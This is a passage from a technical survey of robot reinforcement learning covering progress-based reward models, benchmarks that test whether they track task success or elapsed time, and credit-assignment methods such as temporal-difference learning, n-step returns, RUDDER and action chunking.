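- *Progress* for each frame of the first video. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$.
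- *Success* for each frame of the first video. The target is 1 for the last frame and 0 for the others.
- *Comparison*, the probability that the first video carries out the instruction better than the second.

For the comparison, the network outputs a number $z$, which the function $\sigma$ converts into a probability. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comparison}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(z) & \text{if the first video is better} \\ -\log\,(1-\sigma(z)) & \text{if the second video is better} \end{cases}$$

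and training minimises the sum of this and the losses for progress and success. Software creates the pairs automatically. It matches a success with a failure at the same task, or a video of the right task with one of a different task, or a demonstration with a copy in which part of the movement runs backwards. The comparisons therefore come from known outcomes and edits, and no person states a preference. When the robot practises, Robometer needs only the video so far and outputs progress and success.

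Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues measured what each ingredient added, using 976 new recordings from three institutions. Ranking quality in the table is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of attempts the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. Without ties, a τ of 0.64 means the model ranks 82 per cent of pairs correctly.

| Training | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
|---|---:|---:|
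| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ability to tell good attempts from bad ones doubled, while the correlation with time barely changed. RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter version had a τ of 0.50 on the same recordings. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so both the method and the larger dataset contributed to the improvement.

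On a real arm, Robometer supplied the reward and determined when each attempt ended, so people only had to reset the scene. Within 45 minutes, the success rate of π0, a pretrained VLA, rose from 20 per cent to 85 per cent with Robometer and to 55 per cent with RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, it reached 70 per cent with Robometer but stayed at 20 per cent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest grade when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. This is surprising because RoboReward had been trained on many mismatched instructions, although the version tested was the smaller one.

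### When later means better

Robometer's progress target is $t/T$, the fraction of the demonstration's duration that has elapsed. The tactile reward model TaRL and many other reward models use the same target because it can be computed from any successful demonstration without extra labeling. Using it means assuming that each moment of a demonstration is closer to success than the one before.

Zhai and colleagues state this assumption openly in describing their model, VLAC. It receives two images and an instruction, and estimates how much further along the second image is. If the images come from moments $i$ and $i+\Delta t$ of a demonstration that ends at $T$, the target is

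$$c = \frac{\Delta t}{T-i}$$

In a 20-second demonstration, the change from second 10 to second 15 gets a target of 5/10, or half of what remained to be done. If the operator fumbled the mug at second 12 and had to pick it up again, the target is still 0.5, and every one-second step during the fumble counts as progress.

A more basic problem is that everything associated with success appears late in a successful demonstration. By then, the arm has moved further, the gripper has closed and opened, and the mug is on the shelf. The labels do not show which of these matters. For example, a model could learn to reward a wiping motion whether or not the stain is gone.

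Developers of these models add counterexamples to the training data. Zhai and colleagues include image pairs in reverse order with negative targets, set the target to zero if less than 1 per cent of the image changes, and sometimes attach the wrong instruction. Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that each such edit teaches the model something narrower than the failure it is meant to represent. In a reversed video, the gripper carries a mug smoothly back to the table, but a dropped mug falls and rolls away. A shortened video shows an unfinished task but doesn't show the robot making a mistake that spoils it. A wrong instruction teaches the model to notice when the robot is doing a different task, but a robot that uses the wrong basket is following the right instruction and has done nearly everything it asked for.

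Labels taken from time can still be good enough to train a robot. Zhai and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version of VLAC to reward a smaller policy on four real tasks, including scooping rice and unfolding a mat. After learning from about 100 demonstrations, the policy succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. Within 200 episodes, its success rate rose to between 80 and 100 per cent, averaging 88 per cent. The average was 98 per cent when people also guided the exploration. Each figure comes from only ten trials per task. The experiment also did not compare VLAC with a plain success signal, so it is unclear how much the progress estimates contributed.

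### RRM-Bench-1K: separating the task from the clock

A test made up of successful demonstrations cannot show whether a model tracks progress on the task or only elapsed time. Liang and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of real robots running learned policies, including failed attempts. The videos cover 52 tasks and five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras on each attempt. Annotators marked when the robot met a condition of the task and when that condition stopped holding, and software turned these marks into a score over time. Annotators also recorded whether each camera showed enough to judge the task. In 715 videos it did, in 374 it showed part of what was needed, and in 28 it did not show enough.

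Four contrast tests each separate success from something that usually accompanies it:

- *Action and effect.* The robot makes the right movement but nothing comes of it, as when it presses a switch that does not flip.
- *Constraints.* The robot grasps, carries and releases an object well, but it is the wrong object or the wrong place.
- *Persistence.* The robot achieves part of the task and then undoes it.
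- *Visibility.* The same attempt appears from a camera that shows the decisive moment and from one that doesn't.

The 27 evaluators were 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models and one model that chooses between fixed answers. The general-purpose models answered two kinds of query. In sequence queries, they received the whole video at one frame per second and gave each frame a percentage. In pair queries, they received two frames a second apart and had to choose whether the task had moved forwards or backwards.

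The table gives results for some of the evaluators. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are from sequence queries. Flora-Rewarder grades whole attempts, and VLAC-Cut is a later model, related to VLAC, that was trained on failures and recoveries. A "fall" is a one-second step in which the robot's progress on the task decreased.

| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Ranking of final scores (τ) | Falls caught | Predicted falls that were real |
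|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.27 | 42% | 17% |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC 8B | 0.41 | 0.12 | 29% | 12% |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
| A clock that ignores the video | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% | – |

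The clock gets a perfect value-order correlation because the metric measures agreement with time, which is all the clock outputs. It cannot distinguish any two attempts, and its score never falls when progress is lost. A high correlation therefore shows that a model's scores rise during a successful video, but gives little evidence of how the model will score a failed one. This weakens much of the earlier evidence for these models, because value-order correlation has been the standard metric since GVL.

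#### Choosing between finished attempts

The best models are good at identifying the most successful attempts. In 28 tasks, the robot completed more of the task in some attempts than in others. The attempt to which GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete one in 85 per cent of these tasks, compared with 44 per cent for a random choice. When Robometer ranked all the attempts, every one in its top tenth was a full success, compared with 93 per cent of RoboReward's top tenth and 47 per cent of a random selection. An engineer could therefore use Robometer or RoboReward to choose good attempts for a policy to copy.

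The action and constraint tests contained 34 failures that looked like successes. Liang and colleagues counted how many of them scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. The share was 3 per cent for Flora-Rewarder, 6 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9 per cent for Robometer, 50 per cent for VLAC-Cut and 72 per cent for VLAC 8B. Because 3 per cent is a single attempt, the order of the best three is uncertain, but all three clearly did better than the VLAC models.

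General-purpose models have improved quickly. In Lee and colleagues' tests at the start of 2026, RoboReward 8B was more accurate than GPT-5. By November, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked finished attempts far better than the specialised models in the table, although it had not been trained for the task. The benchmark in the table did not include RoboReward's larger version.

#### Noticing lost progress

None of the 27 evaluators did this reliably. Of the 17,381 steps in which the state of the task changed, 1,702 were falls. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were usually right when they reported a fall in a sequence query, but they missed three quarters of the falls. Most specialised models caught more but also raised many false alarms. RoboReward's output stayed the same on 73 per cent of the steps, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register small changes. Its developers designed it to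 grade finished attempts, so this test is outside its intended use.

The results also depended on the query format. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 24 per cent of falls with sequence queries and 36 per cent with pair queries, but the share of its reported falls that were real dropped from 74 to 33 per cent.

How well the general-purpose models detected a fall in progress depended heavily on its cause. They often detected a dropped object, but their estimates hardly responded when the robot put something in the wrong place. In one video, the robot released a product into the wrong basket and Claude Opus 5.5's estimate rose to full progress. To avoid this error, a model has to compare the destination with the instruction, because the movement itself looks correct.

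Robometer detected 55 per cent of the drops in progress in which a robot undid something it had already achieved, and RoboReward detected none. These 66 drops came from only seven attempts. In one attempt, a robot that was putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. The scores from five of the nine models that Liang and colleagues plotted fell to almost zero, and two models ended with a higher score than before the shelf fell.

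Robometer raised a real arm's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent on a short task, even though it misses most drops in progress. A reward that ranks finished attempts well can be enough when the task is short and the starting policy already succeeds some of the time. A longer task gives the robot more opportunities to lose progress and more time to collect reward afterwards.

#### Recognising a missing view

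Twenty-four of the 26 single-camera evaluators became less accurate when the camera did not show the decisive moment. In one attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt 100 per cent from the front camera and 4 per cent from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer. The low score meant that the wrist video did not show the success, but a training algorithm would treat it as a failure.

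None of the evaluators had a way to report that a video showed too little to judge. On 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models answered "forwards" in 55 to 99 per cent of pair queries. The prompt had told them to choose a direction even if the images were ambiguous, so these answers aren't evidence that the models failed to detect the lack of information. In sequence queries, the same models gave almost constant percentages, which is a sensible response to a video with no information, although the benchmark counted it as an error. Letting a general-purpose model answer "cannot tell" would be easy, but nobody has yet measured how well that works on these videos.

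More cameras help if the model can combine their views. With three views instead of one, GPT-6.1 Sol detected falls more accurately in pair queries, and all four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved. Flora-Rewarder, which received the views as tiles in a single picture, did not improve.

### Disagreement with human evaluators

An attempt can meet every condition of a task and still be one that a person would reject, because the robot spilled something or hit a bowl. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested whether reward models detect such faults. They used groups of real attempts at the same task from RoboArena, where people had scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and measured how often three reward models ranked two attempts in the same order as the human scores. The models were GVL with GPT-5, Robo-Dopamine, and ReWiND, which learns from successful demonstrations and reversed copies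 of them.

Agreement was 72 to 77 per cent for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects to a new position, and 52 to 62 per cent for using tools, where guessing would give 50.

These figures show disagreement, but not whether the models reward too much or too little. The evidence that they reward too much comes from individual videos. In one, the robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without touching a bowl. It knocked the lid into the bowl, but all three models still gave it high rewards. In another, nuts spilled beside the plate while the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. Tian and colleagues scored each attempt by adding up its rewards over time, so early progress could outweigh a later accident. This scoring method, rather than the models' judgement of the result, may explain some of the disagreement.

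They attribute the problem to a shortage of bad behaviour in the training data. Failures cost time and can damage hardware, and teams that train policies by imitation usually throw them away. To test the explanation, they gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt, without retraining it. They tried three versions:

- Written descriptions of common failures at the task made little difference.
- Descriptions with images from real failures improved agreement by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the faults are easy to see.
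- Adding a reward for every moment of the failed attempt improved agreement by about 10 per cent even for pouring and tool use.

GVL itself produced the moment-by-moment rewards. It scored a pair of attempts ten times, and Tian and colleagues kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. With such an example in the prompt, GVL cut its reward when a robot dropped a wiper. It had missed the drop when the prompt contained only descriptions and images. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on a task with no recorded failures. Robometer's results support the same explanation on a larger scale, since adding failed attempts to its training raised τ from 0.54 to 0.64.

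One objection is that cameras cannot show everything that matters, such as how hard a gripper presses. Tian and colleagues reply that people recognise faults such as excessive force without force readings. One proposal is to have reward models estimate their own uncertainty, which would avoid the need to collect examples of dangerous behaviour. But measuring how often a model accepts a failure requires data that include failures.

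## Passing credit back from the outcome to the actions

After a sensor, a person or a reward model scores an attempt, the learning algorithm must determine which of the robot's actions to make more likely. The simplest method gives every action credit for the final result. Other methods estimate how much each action changed the chance of success. These methods can learn from fewer attempts, but their estimates may contain errors that more attempts do not correct.

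### Crediting every action with the result

Monte Carlo methods judge each action by the complete return that followed it. To improve a policy this way, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big[G_t - V(s_t)\big]$$

The gradient is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more likely, and the term in brackets sets the size and sign of that change. In the mug task, an action taken in a state with a value of 0.66 gets credit of +0.34 if the attempt succeeds and −0.66 if it fails, regardless of what the action contributed.

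These credits are correct on average, but very noisy. Suppose an action raises the success rate from 50 to 52 per cent. A test with a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, needs

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.52\times0.48)}{(0.52-0.50)^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

attempts with the action and another 9,800 without it. At half a minute each, that is almost seven days of continuous work. Yet 20 gains of this size would take a robot from 50 to 90 per cent. Learning algorithms don't wait for this much evidence about each action. They make many small changes based on weak evidence and rely on the errors cancelling out, so noise mainly makes learning slower.

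Credit assignment gets harder as tasks get longer. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that the return mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the actions before and after it.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning uses the value function to judge an action before the attempt ends. It starts from the fact that the return is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next decision:

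$$G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Averaging both sides over everything that might happen under the current policy gives

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})\big]$$

An untrained estimate $V$ will not satisfy this equation. The one-step update measures the mismatch, called the temporal-difference error $\delta_t$, and reduces it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

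The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. After the last decision, the value is 0 because no rewards remain.

Suppose software repeatedly processes one successful grasp of 20 decisions, from the first decision to the last. All values start at 0, there is no discounting, and $\alpha = 1$. Only the last decision earns a reward, which is 1. In the first sweep, the first 19 updates change nothing because the rewards and the next states' values are all 0. The last update raises $V(s_{19})$ to 1. In the second sweep, $V(s_{18})$ also becomes 1 because $s_{19}$ now has a value of 1. The value of 1 spreads back one state per sweep and reaches $s_0$ on the twentieth.

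With $\alpha = 1$, a single lucky grasp would set a state's value to 1, so real systems use much lower learning rates. Even with $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward spreads more slowly:

| Sweep | $V(s_{16})$ | $V(s_{17})$ | $V(s_{18})$ | $V(s_{19})$ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

After 20 sweeps, the value of $s_0$ is only about one millionth. It reaches 0.5 after 39.

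This method helps because it combines information about a state from many attempts. In the earlier example, turning the wrist moved the arm from a state worth 0.66 to one worth 0.9. If the mug then slips, Monte Carlo gives the turn a credit of −0.66. The temporal-difference error is still 0.9 − 0.66 = +0.24, the turn's true advantage, because the 0.9 is based on other attempts, where the new position usually led to success.

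This works only if the values are accurate. If the value function wrongly gives the new position 0.6, the turn gets −0.06 every time, and training makes a good action less likely. This consistent error is called bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than noise because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data.

Q-learning applies the same idea to the Q-function. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

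$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a') - Q(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

The target doesn't depend on what the robot actually did next, so Q-learning can use attempts by older policies or human operators.

### Between one step and the whole attempt

An n-step return adds up the next $n$ rewards and uses an estimated value for everything after them:

$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

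With $n = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the grasp reward moves back five decisions per sweep and reaches the start in four sweeps. The estimate depends less on $V$, so errors in $V$ bias it less, but it includes the randomness of five steps instead of one.

Old data are another source of bias, because the recorded actions may be worse than those the current policy would take. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) points out that it is then unclear which policy the value function describes.

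Eligibility traces avoid having to choose a single $n$. Each state has a trace $e(s)$, which rises by 1 when the robot visits the state and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. Each temporal-difference error then updates all states in proportion to their traces:

$$e(s) \leftarrow \gamma\lambda\, e(s) + \mathbf{1}[s = s_t], \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e(s)$$

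The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s=s_t]$ is 1 for the current state and 0 for all others. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, the first successful grasp raises the value of the last state by 1, the one before it by 0.9, and the first state by $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.14. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the one-step update. With $\lambda = 1$, the updates over an attempt add up to roughly the Monte Carlo result. Larger values of $\lambda$ carry credit further back but make the updates depend more on chance.

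Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues developed for training policies, uses the same idea to estimate advantages. It averages the n-step estimates for every $n$, giving each a weight of $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$. The average simplifies to a sum of temporal-difference errors:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

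The table applies this formula to the wrist turn, with eight decisions left and no discounting. It assumes the estimated value stays constant after the turn until the last decision shows whether the grasp has succeeded. The first three columns of estimates use the correct value of 0.9, and the last uses the wrong value of 0.6.

| $\lambda$ | Grasp succeeds | Mug slips | Average | Average with the wrong value |
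|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | +0.24 | +0.24 | +0.24 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | +0.29 | −0.19 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 1 | +0.34 | −0.66 | +0.24 | +0.24 |

Setting $\lambda = 0$ is clearly best when the value estimates are accurate, because it removes the noise, but it gives the turn credit with the wrong sign when they are wrong. In that case, $\lambda = 1$ is still correct on average. An intermediate setting leaves some of the noise and some of the error from wrong values.

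The discount factor $\gamma$ also reduces noise by giving distant rewards less weight. But Schulman and colleagues point out that if the real goal has no discounting, $\gamma < 1$ causes bias even when the value function is perfect, whereas $\lambda < 1$ causes bias only when the value function is inaccurate. In their experiments, a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.995 and $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. Learning took the equivalent of 5.8 days of real time.

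Each temporal-difference error has the same form as a potential-based shaping reward with $V$ as the potential. The method therefore converts a delayed reward into immediate ones and gives less weight to those further in the future. This suits walking, where the robot earned a reward for forward speed every hundredth of a second. With $\gamma = 0.995$, a reward two seconds away keeps 37 per cent of its weight, but household tasks can have much longer delays.

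### How long tasks break these methods

Suppose a robot makes 50 decisions a second and receives its only reward after ten minutes, or 30,000 decisions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward's value at the start is $0.99^{30{,}000}$, or about $10^{-131}$. This is too small for the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks, so the computer rounds it to 0. Success and failure then have the same value for most of the task. The effect can matter even on short tasks. With QT-Opt's lower discount factor of 0.7, a success on the twentieth step was worth about 0.001 at the start, which may help to explain why that setting performed so badly.

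A higher discount factor preserves the reward but makes individual actions harder to compare. Keeping half the reward's value over 30,000 decisions requires $\gamma \approx 0.999977$. One wasted decision then lowers the return by only 0.002 per cent, and a value network would have to be extremely precise to detect the difference. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) describes the same dilemma, in which a low discount factor doesn't work for long tasks with sparse rewards and a high one makes it harder to learn values and estimate advantages.

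High discount factors also slow the correction of errors. Pignatelli and colleagues note that a full round of exact one-step updates multiplies the largest error in the values by at most $\gamma$. This guarantees that the largest error shrinks by at least 10 per cent per round when $\gamma = 0.9$, but by only about 0.002 per cent when $\gamma = 0.999977$. The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

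The second failure comes from using each estimate to calculate the one before it. If every update adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the error at the start of a 20-decision grasp is about 0.02 without discounting. At the start of a 30,000-decision task it is 30, although the true value cannot exceed 1. Q-learning is especially prone to this because it takes a maximum over actions, which tends to select those with overestimated values. Using n-step returns reduces the number of successive estimates by a factor of $n$. Training the value function on complete returns, as π\*0.6 does, avoids this buildup of error but brings back the noise.

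### Testing the effect of the horizon

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether enough data could overcome these problems. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from stored data without further practice. Scripted controllers generated up to a billion steps for each of four simulated tasks, about a thousand times more than usual. In one task, an arm had to move eight cubes to target positions. In two others, it had to solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing one button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid had to walk through a large maze.

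To isolate the effect of long tasks, they gave the policies exact positions instead of camera images and left out goals that differed too much from the data. None of the four standard methods solved every task, and all four scored zero on the cubes. Using networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this, and neither did changing the learning rate, batch size or training time. The same methods generally worked with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recorded behaviour was not the main obstacle.

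But tasks with fewer objects are simpler as well as shorter, so Park and colleagues also tested a combination-lock task with 256 to 4,096 states in a row. Each state had one correct action out of two, and a wrong action sent the agent back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version with 64-step returns.

As the lock got longer, one-step learning deteriorated faster than the other version. The two versions had similar temporal-difference errors, meaning their estimates matched the training targets about equally well. But the one-step values were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the goal. This is good evidence that errors accumulate along the chain, so a low training error is weak evidence that the values of early actions are correct.

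The lock did favour 64-step returns in one respect. Each stretch of data for that version contained either 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones, so a good action was never followed by a recorded mistake. Real robot data usually mix correct and wrong actions within a stretch.

In the robot tasks, Park and colleagues replaced one-step returns with returns over 25 steps for the puzzles and 50 for the other tasks. They also built a method called SHARSA, which works as follows:

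1. A high-level policy, which imitates the data, proposes 32 intermediate goals that the robot might reach in 25 or 50 steps.
2. A value function trained on n-step returns selects the best one.
3. A low-level policy, which also imitates the data, chooses the actions to reach it.

The table gives success rates with a billion steps of data. The first two columns of results use the same learning method and differ only in the length of the return.

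| Task | One-step returns | n-step returns | SHARSA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 21% |

In the maze, n-step returns had already reached 82 per cent after a million training updates, compared with 5 per cent for one-step returns. The cube results show that better values are not always enough. Park and colleagues argue that a policy also has to learn which action suits each combination of state and distant goal, and that this gets harder as the goal gets further away. Intermediate goals simplify this choice.

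More data did not always help. SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36 per cent with 100 million steps to 21 per cent with a billion. All these results come from simulation with exact positions, and a real robot would also have to deal with camera images and unreliable contact.

### A response to the problem of recorded mistakes

Longer returns can undervalue a good action. Suppose a recording shows the arm turning its wrist correctly and then fumbling the mug. A 64-step return gives the turn a low value, even though the current policy would not have fumbled. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) proposes using such recordings only as limits on the values.

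Their method relies on an inequality. After any action, behaving optimally from the next decision onwards cannot be worse on average than following the recorded actions for a while and behaving optimally only after that:

$$Q^*(s_i,a_i) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \dots + \gamma^{j-i-1}r_{j-1} + \gamma^{j-i}\max_a Q^*(s_j,a)\Big]$$

Training still uses the one-step update, but adds a penalty when an estimate falls below this limit. The penalty can therefore raise the value of an early action after a recorded success, but cannot lower it after a recorded fumble. A second penalty lowers a later estimate when that estimate, plus the rewards collected since an earlier state, would exceed the value of acting optimally from that earlier state.

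Abraham and colleagues tested the new method on a sparse-reward version of the humanoid maze. One-step learning scored zero on all five routes. Four-step returns averaged 38.4 per cent, and 64-step returns averaged 6.1 per cent. The new method used 64-step stretches of data and reached 75.7 per cent.

The experiment also shows how badly errors can accumulate. Every reward in the maze was −1 or 0, so no true value could be above 0. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step learning, the average estimate rose above 0 and eventually exceeded 900. The added penalties prevented this and slowed training by only about 5 per cent on average across the main experiments.

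Park and colleagues, by contrast, found that 50-step returns worked well in the maze. The two teams used different data and training methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that no single $n$ is reliably best. Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026), in *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, let the algorithm choose the length for each update. This performed better than fixed-length methods across 50 simulated tasks.

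The inequality holds only on average, but the penalties use individual recordings. If a poor grasp happens to hold once, the penalty can push its value too high. Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the robot's actions in simulation and found that their method still did at least as well as one-step learning. They did not test it on a physical robot, where contact can vary in more complicated ways.

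*Transitive RL* (2025) points out that n-step returns only divide the length of the chain by a constant. Its method estimates the value of a long route by combining the values of two shorter ones. Repeatedly joining halves would cover 30,000 decisions in about 15 rounds. The method requires tasks defined by reaching a goal state, and the evidence for it also comes from simulation. Another approach is to have the robot make fewer decisions, for example by choosing actions in chunks.

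### Redistributing the reward

The methods so far all estimate values or advantages, but there are other ways to define credit. Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit as a function that takes a context, an action and a goal, and gives the action's influence on that goal. The context may be only the present state, or may also include what happened later. They see a trade-off between how informative a measure is and how easy it is to learn. An action's causal effect would be the most reliable measure, but it is very hard to learn from recordings alone. Q-values are easier to learn but may become wrong when the task or the surroundings change.

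Return decomposition replaces one late reward with smaller rewards for the steps that led to it. *RUDDER* (2018) trains a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, to predict an attempt's final return. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the new reward is

$$\tilde{r}_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

If turning the wrist raises the predicted chance of success from 0.66 to 0.9, the turn immediately earns a reward of 0.24. When the rewards for an attempt are added up, the intermediate predictions cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the total equals the final prediction. The network learns directly from complete attempts, whereas one-step learning has to pass the reward back through thousands of estimates.

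In a small artificial task, *RUDDER* took about as long to learn with a reward delay of 35 steps as with a delay of 10. At 35 steps, a Monte Carlo method took 13 times as long as RUDDER, and Q-learning 100 times. However, a network can learn to predict the outcome of a small task much more easily than it can learn to predict from video how well a robot will fold a shirt.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several simpler methods. One trains a network to assign each step a reward so that the rewards add up to the observed return. Another divides the return equally among all the steps, much like the approach Minsky doubted. Equal shares can still be useful when averaged over many attempts, because an action that appears mostly in successes gets a higher average, but these averages cannot distinguish an action that causes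 success from one that usually accompanies it.

Return decomposition has not become a standard method for training physical robots. The progress models described earlier also turn a late outcome into rewards along the way, and two of them, Robometer and VLAC, have improved the performance of real robot arms. But progress models mostly learn from elapsed time in demonstrations, whereas RUDDER learns from the returns of the agent's own attempts.

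### Working backwards from the outcome

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) starts from the result and estimates how relevant each earlier action was to it. This differs from hindsight relabelling, which changes the goal of a recorded attempt. The method learns $h(a \mid s, G)$, the probability that the robot had taken action $a$ in state $s$, given that the return turned out to be $G$. Comparing this with the policy's usual probability gives the advantage:

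$$A^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s,G)}\right)G \;\middle|\; s,a\right]$$

In the mug example, the policy turns the wrist in 40 per cent of all attempts and in 0.4 × 0.9 / 0.66, or about 55 per cent, of successful ones. Each success therefore gives the turn a credit of 1 − 0.40/0.545 = 0.27, and each failure gives it 0. Since 90 per cent of attempts with the turn succeed, its average credit over those attempts is 0.24, the same advantage as before.

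An action that makes no difference is equally common in successes and failures. Its two probabilities are the same, so it gets zero credit in every attempt. Monte Carlo would give it positive credit after each success and negative credit after each failure, which would take many attempts to cancel out.

Another version uses a later state in place of the return. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that a network can learn these probabilities by supervised learning, predicting the recorded action from the present state and a future one. Each later reward is then weighted by how relevant the action was to reaching it, rather than just by how soon it arrived.

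*Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that the true hindsight probabilities are usually unknown. Small errors in estimating them can have large effects because the formula divides by the estimates. If an action's usual probability is 0.4 and its true hindsight probability is 0.05, a success should give it a credit of −7. Estimating the hindsight probability as 0.02 changes the credit to −19. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) tried to make the ratio more stable.

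*Hindsight Credit Assignment* tested the idea on a set of illustrative tasks, and the method has not become common on physical robots either. One likely reason is that the formula needs the policy's probability for each action. Abraham and colleagues note that these probabilities are inconvenient to obtain from diffusion and flow-matching policies, which many recent robots use. These policies generate an action by gradually refining random noise and do not directly output the action's probability.

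### When credit is not the problem

A robot may fail to improve because of poor exploration rather than poor credit assignment. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* separates exploration, which is finding useful data, from credit assignment, which is learning from them. If the arm has never lifted the mug, no method of dividing credit can help. It first needs a way to succeed. Popov and colleagues provided one in a stacking task by starting some attempts from almost finished stacks. If the robot sometimes succeeds but its success rate stays the same, poor credit assignment is a more plausible cause.

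Missing information can look similar. Suppose the mug's handle is on the left in half of the attempts and on the right in the rest, but the gripper hides it from the camera. A grasp from the left succeeds only when the handle is on the left. Both situations produce the same image, so the value function gives both a value of about 0.5, and a policy that sees only this image cannot reliably choose the correct side to grasp from.

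Hidden information can also cause the wrong action to get credit. If the handle comes into view three decisions after the action that mattered, the estimated value suddenly rises or falls, and one-step learning credits or blames whatever the arm did at that moment. RUDDER's predictions could jump at the same point. A second camera or a touch sensor would address the cause. If an earlier image showed the handle, a memory of past observations would also work.

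## Shortening the sequence that credit must cross

A robot that makes 50 decisions a second makes 30,000 in a ten-minute task. Engineers can reduce the number of uncertain decisions between an action and its result instead of improving the value estimates for all 30,000. They can reward each stage separately, change the goal after the attempt, start the attempt closer to the end of the task, or have the robot choose longer movements.

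### Choosing a second of motion at once

A policy that chooses action chunks one second long makes 600 decisions in ten minutes, so one-step learning has to pass the reward back through 600 estimates instead of 30,000. A discount factor of 0.9988 is enough to preserve about half the reward's value at the first decision. A wasted chunk lowers the return by about 0.12 per cent, compared with 0.002 per cent for a single wasted action, and the larger difference is easier for a value network to detect.

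Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, applied this idea to Q-learning and called the method Q-chunking. Its Q-function takes a state and the next $h$ actions, written $a_{t:t+h}$:

$$Q(s_t, a_{t:t+h}) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{t+h-1} + \gamma^h Q(s_{t+h}, a_{t+h:t+2h})$$

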